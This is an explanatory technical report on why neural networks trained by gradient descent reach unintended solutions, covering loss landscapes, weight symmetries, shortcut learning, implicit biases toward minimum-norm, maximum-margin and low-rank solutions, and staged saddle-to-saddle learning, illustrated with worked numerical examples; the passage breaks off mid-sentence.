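# Why neural networks trained by gradient descent find unintended solutions

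## Losses, minima and what makes a solution unintended

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes an output, such as a score for each possible label. Instead of writing the rule that links the two, engineers collect examples with the right answers attached, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's outputs match those answers. The trained network often works on new examples too, though not always for the reason the engineers had in mind. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an X-ray classifier that appeared to detect pneumonia. It had learned to recognise individual hospitals, for instance from a metal token visible on the scans, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each one. It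 did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

The hospital rule fitted the examples, and so would a rule based on signs of disease in the lungs. The rest of this report is about why training arrives at one rule when several would fit, and this section introduces the terms needed to discuss that.

### Going downhill

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, most of which are weights. Each unit in a layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds the products and one more parameter, its bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero.

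Training needs a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. This is the loss, an average over the n training examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, f(xᵢ; θ) for the network's output on the i-th input, yᵢ for the right answer, and ℓ for a penalty such as the squared difference between the two. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, which give the change in the loss when that parameter grows a little. Gradient descent repeats one step many times:

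new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

Because of the minus sign, each parameter moves in the direction that lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all the examples is slow, so engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

The step uses only the slope at the current point. Whether that is enough to find the lowest loss depends on the shape of the loss. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, so that the graph looks like a single bowl or trough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that convex problems are tractable because the tangent at any point never rises above the graph. A point with zero slope is then a global minimum, meaning that no other point has a lower loss. Neural network losses are generally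 non-convex, so a point with zero slope may not be a global minimum.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the difference between local and global minima with the curve x·cos(πx) between −1 and 2. From left to right, the curve falls into a shallow dip at about x = −0.27, climbs to a low peak at about 0.27, drops into a much deeper valley at about 1.09, and rises again. Gradient descent with small steps ends in the dip if it starts at 0.2 and in the valley if it starts at 0.4. The dip is a local minimum, lower than everything near it but higher than the valley, which is the global minimum. Each lies in its own basin, a region of low loss surrounded by higher loss. The curve x³ is flat at zero but keeps falling to the left. A point like this, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some direction, is a saddle point. The name comes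 from surfaces such as x² − y², which rise along one axis and fall along the other. Gradient descent can become very slow near a saddle point.

### One function many times over, or many functions

A non-convex loss does not necessarily lead to unintended solutions, even though it lets the starting point decide where training ends. For example, a network with one input and two weights in a row has the output w₂·w₁·x. If its only training example is the input 1 with the right answer 1, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, while the point halfway between them, (0, 0), is a saddle point with a loss of 1, so the loss is not convex. But both solutions, as well as (2, ½), compute the same function, whose output equals its input. *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (2014) explains that fitting a linear model is a convex problem,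 and that writing the same model as a chain of layers makes the problem non-convex, yet all the minima of the layered version are global.

Full-sized networks have this redundancy on an enormous scale. Swapping two units in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output), along with the weights that lead into and out of them, leaves every output unchanged. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) expresses this with a reordering matrix P, replacing the layer's weights W with PW and its biases b with Pb, then multiplying the next layer's weights by the transpose of P to undo the reordering. A layer of K units has K! orderings (K × (K−1) × … × 1), and *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) gives the total as the product of these factorials over the hidden layers, provided no two units in a layer have identical parameters. For a network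 with three layers of 512 units, *Git Re-Basin* puts the count at about 10^3498, compared with at most about 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

This symmetry alone makes the loss non-convex, as Grosse and Ba show in *CSC421/2516 Lectures 7–8*. Averaging the parameters over all K! orderings of a hidden layer's units gives every unit the same weights, so the layer becomes K copies of one unit. If the loss were convex, this averaged network would have to do at least as well as the original, which is absurd.

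Some redundancy is continuous. With ReLU units, one can multiply the weights into a unit by any positive factor and divide the weights out of it by the same factor without changing any output. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, explain that continuous changes of this kind stretch a minimum into a connected valley, whereas renumbering the units produces separate copies of it. Neither kind of change affects whether a solution is intended, because neither changes the function the network computes.

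Even a convex loss can have minima that are different functions. Suppose a network has two inputs and one weight for each, so that its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a right answer of 1. The loss, (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², is convex, and every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 is a global minimum. The solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore fit the training data equally well, but the first uses only the first input and the second uses only the second. If a new case has a first input of 1 and a second input of 0, they output 1 and 0 respectively. Gradient descent started at (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), the solution with the smallest weights. A tendency like this, to reach one solution rather than others with the same loss, is an implicit bias of the training procedure.

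Many functions are possible here because the network has more parameters than the data can determine. Such a network is called overparameterised, and most large networks are. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) proves that if a network with smooth units has n parameters and must match d single-number answers, the settings with zero loss generically form a surface of n − d dimensions, if any exist. With a million parameters and ten thousand examples, that surface has 990,000 dimensions. Part of this freedom comes from the redundancy just described, and part from what Zhao, Walters and Yu call data-dependent symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that keep the outputs the same on a given set of examples but may alter them on any other input.

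A function that fits the training data perfectly can be very different from a sensible rule. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed this by replacing the labels of a training set with random ones. Standard image networks still reached zero training error, in only a small multiple of the usual time, but scored no better than chance on test data. An architecture that can fit noise this easily can also fit real data in many ways, so a perfect training score is weak evidence that it has found a good one.

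### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules, meaning any way of assigning labels to inputs, into four sets, each contained in the one before:

1. All possible rules. Most are useless, like a rule that answers "star" whenever an image contains a white pixel.
2. Rules that fit the training data.
3. Rules that also pass a test on similar data. Engineers usually obtain such data by setting aside a random share of their collection before training.
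4. The intended solution, which also passes out-of-distribution tests, that is, tests on data that differ systematically from the training data.

A shortcut is a rule in the third set but not the fourth. It works on data like the training data but fails when some incidental pattern changes.

They built a small example to show the gap. The training set has 4,000 images of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a star and half with a moon. Stars appear only in the top right and bottom left quarters, moons only in the other two. At least three rules separate the classes perfectly: the shape of the object, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), and the location. The location rule only has to add up the white pixels in the two star quarters, subtract those in the two moon quarters, and output "star" if the result is positive.

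People shown these pictures classify them by shape. Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit has a separate weight for every pixel, with three layers of 1,024 units. It classified all the training images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 51.0% on 2,000 test images with the objects placed anywhere on the canvas. This is about the accuracy expected from the location rule, since a randomly placed star lands half the time in a quarter where stars appeared during training. Location is a spurious feature in this task because it predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to what the designers wanted.

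A convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, scored 100% on both sets. Geirhos and colleagues note that its design prevents the location shortcut. But a rule that counts white pixels would also have passed, because the test moved the objects without resizing them, so the score doesn't show that the network learned shape. Telling the two rules apart requires a test with objects of random size.

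Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that whether a rule counts as intended depends on who is judging. Suppose the designers had wanted a machine that reports which pair of trays an object is in, and one pair happened to hold only stars and the other only moons. Location would then be the intended solution and shape the shortcut, even though the images, the loss and the final parameters would be the same. The loss includes only examples, answers and a penalty, not what the designers want. For hard tasks they cannot add this, because nobody knows how to state the intended rule formally, which is why they turned to learning from examples. But they can choose the examples, and a few hundred stars in the moon quarters would have given the location rule a high loss.

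### Four different failures

People apply the word "unintended" to outcomes with quite different causes. The tests they pass tell most of them apart.

| Outcome | Fits the training data | Passes a test on similar data | Passes out-of-distribution tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gets stuck | No | No | No |
| Overfitting | Yes | No | No |
| Shortcut | Yes | Yes | No |
| Right outputs, wrong internal computation | Yes | Yes | Yes, on those tried |

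Training can stall at a poor local minimum, at a saddle point, or where the slope is nearly zero. Researchers long feared poor local minima in particular. *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* reports the loss of seven successfully trained models along the straight line from each model's random starting parameters to its trained ones. For most of the models, the loss fell smoothly all the way. One convolutional network had a wide, low barrier near the start, and one generative model had a poor local minimum on the line, which SGD had gone around during training. The sample did not include networks that train badly, so the results may make SGD look better than it is.

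Theoretical arguments support the same conclusion. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review arguments that saddle points vastly outnumber poor local minima when there are many parameters. These arguments borrow from the physics of disordered magnets, and their assumptions remain unverified for practical architectures. In any case, getting stuck cannot explain the stars and moons example, because the network fitted every training image.

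Overfitting means matching the training examples in a way that does not carry over even to new examples of the same kind. The textbook illustrates it by adding a wobble to the true curve. Adding 0.2·cos(5πx) to x·cos(πx) moves the lowest point from about x = 1.09 to about x = 1.02, so a procedure that finds the new lowest point exactly still misses the true one. The networks with random labels are the extreme case of overfitting. Statisticians used to treat a perfect fit as a warning sign of overfitting, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses why modern networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data.

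A shortcut can pass the test that exposes overfitting. Classical learning theory judges a rule by its true risk, the probability that it mislabels a new example drawn from the same source as the training data. The location rule for stars and moons has zero true risk, so a guarantee of low true risk does not protect against it. High loss does not necessarily separate a shortcut from the intended solution either. Huang and Deng cite a proof by Nguyen that in sufficiently overparameterised networks with piecewise-linear units, such as ReLU, all the global minima form one connected set. If the shape rule and the location rule both reach the lowest loss in such a network, a path of low loss joins them, but it has no slope to lead training from one to the other.

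The remaining case, in which a network gives the right output on every test anyone has tried but computes it in a way its designers would not recognise, is the hardest to establish. Geirhos and colleagues warn against assuming that systems that perform equally well use the same strategy, a mistake familiar to psychologists who have watched animals solve a task using an unsuspected cue. Often the computation will be a shortcut that would fail some test nobody has tried yet, as it would be if the convolutional network turned out to count pixels. But a lookup table with the correct label for every possible image would never fail a test, and few people would say it recognises shapes. No number of output tests can detect a difference of that kind, so researchers have to examine the computation itself.

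## Which solution gradient descent picks when many fit the data

In the earlier example with two equal inputs, gradient descent from zero gave both inputs the same weight. When one input is larger, it gives them unequal weights. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has a large feature, x₁ = 2, a small feature, x₂ = 1, and a target output of 5. The loss is (2w₁ + w₂ − 5)², which is convex, and every pair of weights on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fits the example perfectly. Suppose also that the designers wanted the network to use only the small feature, which requires the weights (0, 5).

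### Least squares and the shortest solution

The gradient of this loss is 2(2w₁ + w₂ − 5) · (2, 1). The factor before (2, 1) is a single number, so every step moves the weights along the direction (2, 1). Weights that start at (0, 0) therefore stay multiples of (2, 1), and the only multiple that fits the data is (2, 1) itself. The large feature then contributes 4 of the 5 units of output, and the small feature contributes 1. If the large feature is zero in a new case, the network outputs 1, while the intended rule would still output 5.

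With more training examples, the gradient is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by a number that depends on the error for that example. Weights that start at zero stay in the span of the data, which is the set of all such sums. Any other fitting solution differs from the one in the span by a vector at right angles to every training input. Adding that vector leaves the training outputs unchanged but makes the weight vector longer. So if gradient descent reaches zero loss, it reaches the fitting solution with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Zhao gives the full proof. In the example, the fitting solutions are (2, 1) + k·(1, −2), with a squared norm of 5 + 5k². The intended rule has k = −2 and a squared norm of 25, five times the minimum.

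The loss contains no penalty on large weights, yet training behaves as if it did. Zhao shows that if we add a penalty on the squared norm of the weights and let its strength λ shrink to zero, we reach the same solution. Here the penalised weights are (2, 1) · 5/(5 + λ), which approach (2, 1).

This preference depends on the units of measurement, because each feature's contribution is proportional to the square of its size. That is why the ratio is 4 to 1. If the engineers had recorded the small feature in units a quarter as big, it would carry the same information, but its value would be 4, the weights would end at (½, 1), and the contributions would be 1 and 4.

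The starting point also affects which solution training reaches, even though the loss is convex. Training never changes the part of the weights at right angles to the data, so it ends at the fitting solution nearest to where it began. Weights that start at (−2, 4), which also give an output of zero on the training example, end at the intended (0, 5). However, someone would have to know the intended rule already to choose that start. The order of the training examples makes no difference, because SGD's updates are also sums of training inputs.

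Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study the same problem for linear regression in general. They split each input into a core feature and a spurious one. In their example, they take a photograph of a boat and replace the foreground with a truck. They derive how strongly the trained model relies on the spurious feature, which depends on how the features vary together and on the strength of any explicit weight penalty. Because linear regression has a convex loss, shortcuts don't require non-convexity.

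### The same network with squared weights

The example becomes non-convex if each weight is written as a square, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and gradient descent adjusts u₁ and u₂. The network can still represent the intended rule and every other solution that fits the data and has no negative weights. The loss is now (2u₁² + u₂² − 5)², which is not convex because it is zero at u = (√2.5, 0) and u = (−√2.5, 0) but 25 at the origin, halfway between them. The gradient is zero at the origin, so training has to start somewhere else. Suppose both weights start at the same positive value a.

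Write e for the error, 2w₁ + w₂ − 5. With very small steps, u₁ changes at the rate −8e·u₁ and u₂ at the rate −4e·u₂. The chain rule then gives the rates for the weights themselves:

rate of w₁ = −16e·w₁  
rate of w₂ = −8e·w₂

Each weight changes in proportion to its own size, like money earning compound interest, and w₁ has twice the interest rate. By the time w₂ has grown by a factor g, w₁ has grown by g². Hence w₁/a = (w₂/a)², or

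w₁ = w₂² / a

Combining this with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 gives w₂ = (a/4) · (√(1 + 40/a) − 1). The table shows the result for several starting weights.

| Starting weight a | Final weights (w₁, w₂) | Units from the large feature | Units from the small feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | (2.49, 0.016) | 4.98 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | (2, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | (1.82, 1.35) | 3.65 | 1.35 |
| 10 | (0.95, 3.09) | 1.91 | 3.09 |
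| 100 | (0.21, 4.58) | 0.42 | 4.58 |

Every row has the same training example and fits it perfectly. When the weights start tiny, the large feature's weight grows enough to fit the example before the small feature's weight has grown much. This leads to learning in stages, the subject of the next section. When the weights start above 5/3, the output is too high at first, so training shrinks both weights. It shrinks the large feature's weight at twice the rate, so when the weights start above 5, the small feature supplies more than half of the final output.

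It would be wrong to conclude that large starting weights favour the intended feature. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyse a version in which each weight is a difference of two squares that start out equal. Its output is zero at the start however large the squares are. If each square starts at a and training reaches zero loss, they prove that it picks the fitting solution with the smallest value of

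a · Σ q(wᵢ/a), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

For large a, this quantity behaves like the sum of the squared weights, and for small a like the sum of their absolute values, known as the L1 norm. In the running example, (2.5, 0) has the smallest L1 norm and (2, 1) has the smallest Euclidean norm. A start of 0.0001 again gives about (2.49, 0.016), but a start of 1 gives about (2.04, 0.92), and the result approaches (2, 1) as the start grows. None of these solutions is near the intended (0, 5). So the effect of a large start depends on how a network builds its weights from its parameters, even among networks that can represent the same fitting solutions.

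Woodworth and colleagues prove that gradient descent gets close to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm when the initial weights are only moderately large, but their guarantee for the smallest L1 norm requires exponentially small initial weights. With more layers, the initial weights don't need to be as small to produce the L1 behaviour.

A preference for few features can be what the designers need. Woodworth and colleagues consider a regression problem with d features, of which only r matter. The solution with the smallest L1 norm needs on the order of r·log d examples to generalise well, whereas the one with the smallest Euclidean norm needs on the order of d. With a million features of which ten matter, the first needs far fewer examples. In the running example, however, the same preference removes the intended feature almost entirely.

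### Classification and the widest margin

Classifiers usually train on a different kind of loss, such as log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the network's output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. This loss falls as m grows but never reaches zero. Once a linear model separates the classes, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit, though only their direction affects the predicted class.

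In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out that direction. For any linearly separable data and any starting point, if the step size is small enough, the direction of the weights approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training example. More exactly, after t steps the weights are ŵ·log t plus a remainder that grows far more slowly, where ŵ is the shortest weight vector with m ≥ 1 on every example.

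This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. An example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m), where m is its margin, so as the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary dominate the updates. The weights become a sum of those examples, and the starting point becomes negligible. After t steps, the loss has fallen like 1/t, but the error in the direction of the weights falls much more slowly, like 1/log t, so the boundary can keep moving long after the model has classified every training example correctly.

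In a classification version of the running example, one class has the features (2, 1) and the other has (−2, −1). Either feature alone separates the classes, but ŵ is (0.4, 0.2), which relies mainly on the large one. A new case with the features (−2, 1) gets an output of −0.6, which puts it in the wrong class if the small feature determines the correct one. Every starting point eventually leads to the same direction, whereas in the regression example a lucky start could lead to the intended rule. The loss is convex in both examples.

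The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) cites standard bounds implying that a separator with a large margin does well on new data from the same source. Such a separator can still rely on a shortcut, as in the stars and moons example.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) attributes shortcuts to this preference for wide margins. It shows that a linear model can depend on a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label perfectly and the model has no more parameters than the data can determine. But the preference for wide margins can't be the whole explanation, because *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that linear networks also take shortcuts when trained with squared error, which doesn't push the margin to grow. The regression example above is one such case.

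Researchers have since extended part of the margin result to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. *Position* (2026) cites experiments by Lyu and Li on handwritten digits and small photographs, in which the margin kept growing after the networks had fitted the training data. But the theorem for these networks is weaker than the one for linear models. According to *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026), it shows that training approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. In a non-convex problem, such a point need not have the widest margin.

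### Low-rank matrices

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) studied the case where the unknown is a matrix X and the data are a few weighted sums of its entries. They wrote X as UUᵀ, the product of a square matrix U and its transpose, and ran gradient descent on U. This factorisation is like a two-layer network without ReLU, and it generalises the squared weights above.

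In one experiment, the true matrix was 50 by 50 with rank 2, meaning that two of its rows determine all the others. The experiment used 300 measurements, far fewer than the 1,275 independent entries of a symmetric matrix this size. Gradient descent on the entries of X fitted the measurements but did not recover the matrix. Gradient descent on U, starting near zero and taking small steps, recovered it well, although nothing in the set-up limited the rank.

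The solutions also had a low nuclear norm, which for matrices of the form UUᵀ is the sum of the diagonal entries. A low nuclear norm tends to go with a low rank. For instance, suppose such a matrix is 2 × 2 and has 1 in every position except the bottom right. The remaining entry can be any number from 1 upwards. Choosing 1 gives the smallest nuclear norm and makes the two rows identical, so the rank is 1.

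Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that, as the starting point shrinks towards zero, gradient descent always ends at the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm of all the matrices that fit the data. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The squared weights are a special case in which the matrices are diagonal.

The general conjecture is false. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, credit the formal refutation to Li and colleagues' *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020). That paper still finds that small initial values matter for reaching low-rank solutions. *Bilinear Sequence Regression* (2024) shows that in a related model, with certain amounts of data, gradient descent from small initial values recovers the true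 solution, while minimizing the nuclear norm does not. Gradient descent is therefore biased towards low rank, but the nuclear norm describes that bias only approximately.

### When the path matters

The proof for commuting matrices also shows why the general case is hard. When the matrices commute, the solution depends on the total correction that training has made for each measurement, not on the order of the corrections. The result therefore holds even if each step uses only some of the measurements. When the matrices don't commute, correcting for A and then B gives a different result from correcting for B and then A. Gunasekar and colleagues note that with even two such measurements, some sequence of corrections can generally approach any matrix of the allowed form. Explaining where gradient descent ends then requires tracking the errors that occur during training.

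Vardi and Shamir found the same difficulty in a single ReLU unit with three weights. Their three training inputs are (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with targets 16, 18 and 0. For any positive γ, the weights that fit are (5, −1, s) with s no greater than 1. The first two inputs fix the first two weights, and the unit outputs zero on the third input as long as its weighted sum, γ(s − 1), isn't positive. The solution with the smallest Euclidean norm has s = 0. Gradient descent from zero, with infinitely small steps, instead ends with s at about −0.04 when γ is 1, −0.11 when γ is 2 and −0.21 when γ is 5.

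The early part of training explains this. At first the middle weight rises above zero, which gives the input (0, γ, γ) a positive output, and training lowers the last weight to correct this. As the middle weight later falls towards −1, the weighted sum for that input turns negative and ReLU replaces it with zero. The input then stops contributing to the gradient, and the last weight stays at the value it has reached.

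The same solutions fit the data for all three values of γ, but training picks a different one each time. A score that depends only on the weights and has a single lowest point among these solutions therefore cannot predict all three choices. Vardi and Shamir prove the stronger result that any score gradient descent always minimises among the zero-loss solutions must be the same for all non-zero weights, so it cannot be used to predict which solution training will pick. They also prove an approximate rule, that the norm of the selected weights is at most twice the smallest norm that fits the data.

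Convex least squares also has many solutions, but the starting point and the data determine which one gradient descent reaches, whatever route it takes. With a non-convex loss, the route can matter, because an error can have a lasting effect on the weights even long after training has corrected it. This doesn't always happen, and the squared weights are one exception. The contrast with convex problems isn't absolute either, since Vardi and Shamir also mention specially constructed convex problems in which variants of gradient descent don't end at the nearest solution.

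### What is proved for ReLU networks

That example used deliberately difficult data, whereas Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, study random data with many more features than examples. In the simplest case, there are n examples and d independent features of equal variance. They prove that if d exceeds a large constant times n², one ReLU unit, or a pair with opposite signs, ends very close to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm among those that fit the data. The distance from that solution shrinks in proportion to √(n/d), but for the pair it is never zero.

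The proof works because random inputs with many features are almost at right angles to one another, so correcting one example barely disturbs the rest. After one step in the two-unit network, one unit handles the examples with positive answers and the other handles those with negative answers, and this division stays fixed. The proof also requires small initial weights at which every example activates every unit. From ordinary random initial weights, a single unit can stay inactive on an example permanently and get stuck at a poor local minimum. Lai and colleagues extend the result beyond two units only for special initial weights, and leave realistic ones as an open problem.

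These conditions exclude many of the cases that matter for shortcuts, because a spurious feature shared by many examples makes their inputs overlap. In the version of the theorem for non-random data, the overlap between any two examples must be much smaller than 1/n of an example's squared length. A background colour that dominates thousands of images would break that condition.

Liang and colleagues, by contrast, allow nearly any data but require a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width. They train it using SGD with a little added noise and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. At unlimited width, training reaches the same final distribution of units from any starting point, even though the loss is non-convex in the individual weights. As the noise goes to zero, the units' incoming weights and biases line up along a finite number of directions, and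 the network computes a function made of flat pieces. The number of directions is at most 2P − 1, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups. In a demonstration with 1,000 hidden units, only a few directions remained.

This shows what kind of function training selects, but not which one. The equation for the final distribution has that distribution on both sides, so it gives no explicit formula. The preference is also only partly implicit, because weight decay is an explicit penalty. No general formula is known for the solution selected when a finite ReLU network with several layers is trained from a random start on ordinary data.

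### Estimating the preference from trained networks

Another approach is to measure the preference, as Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) do in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*. Training often ends at a point where the loss still has a slope. They treat that point as the minimum of the loss plus an unknown penalty, so the penalty's slope there must be equal and opposite to the loss's. They then choose a family of penalties, such as λ times the squared norm of the weights, and find the λ for which the penalty's slope comes closest to cancelling the loss's.

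The method passed several tests with known answers. It recovered penalties of intermediate strength that the researchers had added to deep ReLU networks. It also recovered the penalty that theory predicts for linear regression with early stopping, using the end points of training on several data sets. It did less well with dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. In networks that classify handwritten digits, a penalty on the squared norm accounted for only a small part of the remaining slope. Retraining with the estimated penalty in place of dropout didn't reproduce the original test performance.

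A more basic limit is that the method would not detect what determines the solution in the running example. The loss has zero slope at the weights (2, 1), so the method would estimate a penalty of zero. Rudoler and colleagues also have a version that compares each update with the gradient, but it would find nothing either, because plain gradient descent follows the gradient exactly. Training still reached the solution with the smallest norm out of infinitely many, because the weights started at zero and could move only along (2, 1).

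## Why simple solutions are learned first

With tiny starting weights, the squared-weights network in the previous section learned the large feature and almost nothing of the small one. Larger networks that start with small weights often learn in stages. The loss stays almost flat for a while, drops sharply, then flattens again. With each drop, the network adds something to the function it computes, and the earliest functions tend to be simple. Because engineers stop training at some point, a network may learn only the simplest part of what its training data contain.

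### One component at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved one case with a formula. Their network has two layers of weights, several inputs and outputs, and no nonlinear function. The inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and equally variable. The relationship between inputs and outputs then splits into separate components. Each component pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two vary together in the training data. (In matrix terms, the strengths are the singular values of the input-output correlation matrix.)

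The network represents each component as a product of two weights, one leading into the hidden layer and one leading out. If the two start out equal and the components do not interfere with one another, their product a changes at the rate 2a(s − a). Starting from a₀, its value at time t is

a(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀)

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. While a is small, it grows like compound interest, as the squared weights did, and a stronger component has a higher interest rate. Growth stops when a reaches s.

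Suppose two components have strengths 4 and 1, and both start at 0.001. A component with strength s and starting value a₀ is half learned at time t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s), which is about 1.04 for the strong component and 3.45 for the weak one.

| Time | Strong component (target 4) | Weak component (target 1) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 17.0 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 6.2 |
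| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 0.002 |

If the engineers stop at time 2, the network has learned almost all of the strong component and about 5% of the weak one. The error has fallen by about 95%, so they might well think training is nearly finished. If the weak component was the one they cared about, the network is of little use to them.

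Smaller starting weights make the stages more distinct. When a₀ is one millionth, the components are half learned at times 1.90 and 6.91, but each rise takes as long as before. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves a general version of this. As the starting weights shrink, the waiting times grow in proportion to the logarithm of 1 over their size, while the transitions stay short. During each wait, the network computes the target function without its weaker components.

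These stages depend on the non-convex loss. In a network with a single layer of weights, the loss is convex and each component changes at the rate s − a, so both components would be half learned at about t = 0.69. (If the inputs weren't whitened, a convex model could also learn some components faster than others, but without the initial plateau.)

Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations on 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated by a five-level branching tree. The formula roughly matched the results for linear networks that started from small random weights and for a network with tanh units, which apply a smooth S-shaped function to their summed inputs. They warn that the match for the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

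### From saddle to saddle

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) explains the stages for a wider range of networks. The explanation starts from fixed points, parameter settings where the gradient is zero.

A network with three hidden units that fits its data as well as three units can is at a fixed point of gradient descent, where the gradient is zero. Adding a fourth unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero doesn't change the function the network computes. The gradient for the new outgoing weight is proportional to the new unit's output, which is zero for most common kinds of unit. The gradient for the incoming weights is proportional to the outgoing weight, which is also zero. So the larger network is at a fixed point too, usually a saddle point, because a fourth unit with suitable weights could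 lower the loss. Copying an existing unit and dividing its outgoing weight between the two copies also produces a fixed point. A wide network therefore has fixed points corresponding to the best one-unit solution, the best two-unit solution and so on.

Training can move between these points while the wide network continues to act like a narrow one. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one unit. Two ReLU units with proportional weights also stay proportional. If training is near the one-unit saddle and one more unit, or a group of units acting as one, grows while the rest remain negligible, the network closely follows a path that a two-unit network could take. The loss drops, then levels off as the network approaches a fixed point of the two-unit network, which is another saddle of the wide one. Eventually another unit, or group acting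 as one, grows large enough to matter. This repeats until the network has enough effective units to fit the data.

The weights grow a few units at a time for different reasons in different networks. In linear networks, the data cause this. If the data have two components with strengths of 4 and 1, and the weights start around 0.001, the weights along the weaker component are still around 0.006 when those along the stronger one approach 1. All the hidden units line up with the strong component and act as a single unit. Random differences between the starting weights are the cause in linear self-attention, a simplified version of the mechanism that lets language models combine information from different positions in a text. As a rough illustration, suppose each unit grows at a rate equal to the square of its size. If two units start at 0.002 and 0.001, the first reaches 1 at time 499, when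 the second is still at about 0.002.

A simple solution here is one that needs few units, and the type of unit depends on the architecture. In a linear network, it has low rank, meaning few components. In a ReLU network, it has few kinks, the places where the function changes slope. In a convolutional network, it uses few kernels, the small sets of weights applied across the image. In an attention model, it uses few attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention mechanism.

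This notion of simplicity needn't match what people find simple. In the stars and moons example, the location rule is a single weighted sum of pixels, so a fully connected network can compute it with one or two hidden units. Recognising a star anywhere on the canvas presumably takes far more units. The location rule is therefore the kind of solution such a network would learn early, although the theory doesn't fully cover that network. Zhang and colleagues prove their results about fixed points and narrow paths for deep networks in general, but they analyse how training moves between saddles only in two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units. For deeper networks, they rely on simulations.

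*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) proves part of the deep case. It studies how a network with tiny weights leaves its first saddle, where all the weights are zero. Along the fastest way out, the weight matrices in later layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value exceeds the others by a factor on the order of ℓ^(1/4), which is 2 in layer 16. The ReLU function has little effect in the later layers. The first few layers can have a higher rank, and the paper gives a small data set for which the first layer has rank two.

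At first, the network therefore reduces its input to roughly one number, though the early layers may compute that number in a complicated way. The corresponding measure of simplicity is bottleneck rank, the fewest numbers that an intermediate stage of the function must carry. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that training then visits saddles of increasing bottleneck rank, but their proof covers only the first escape from a saddle.

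### Variables that have to be found together

The number of units isn't the only thing that makes a function slow to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, consider inputs made up of d numbers, each randomly +1 or −1, and targets that depend on only a few of them. Two of their examples are

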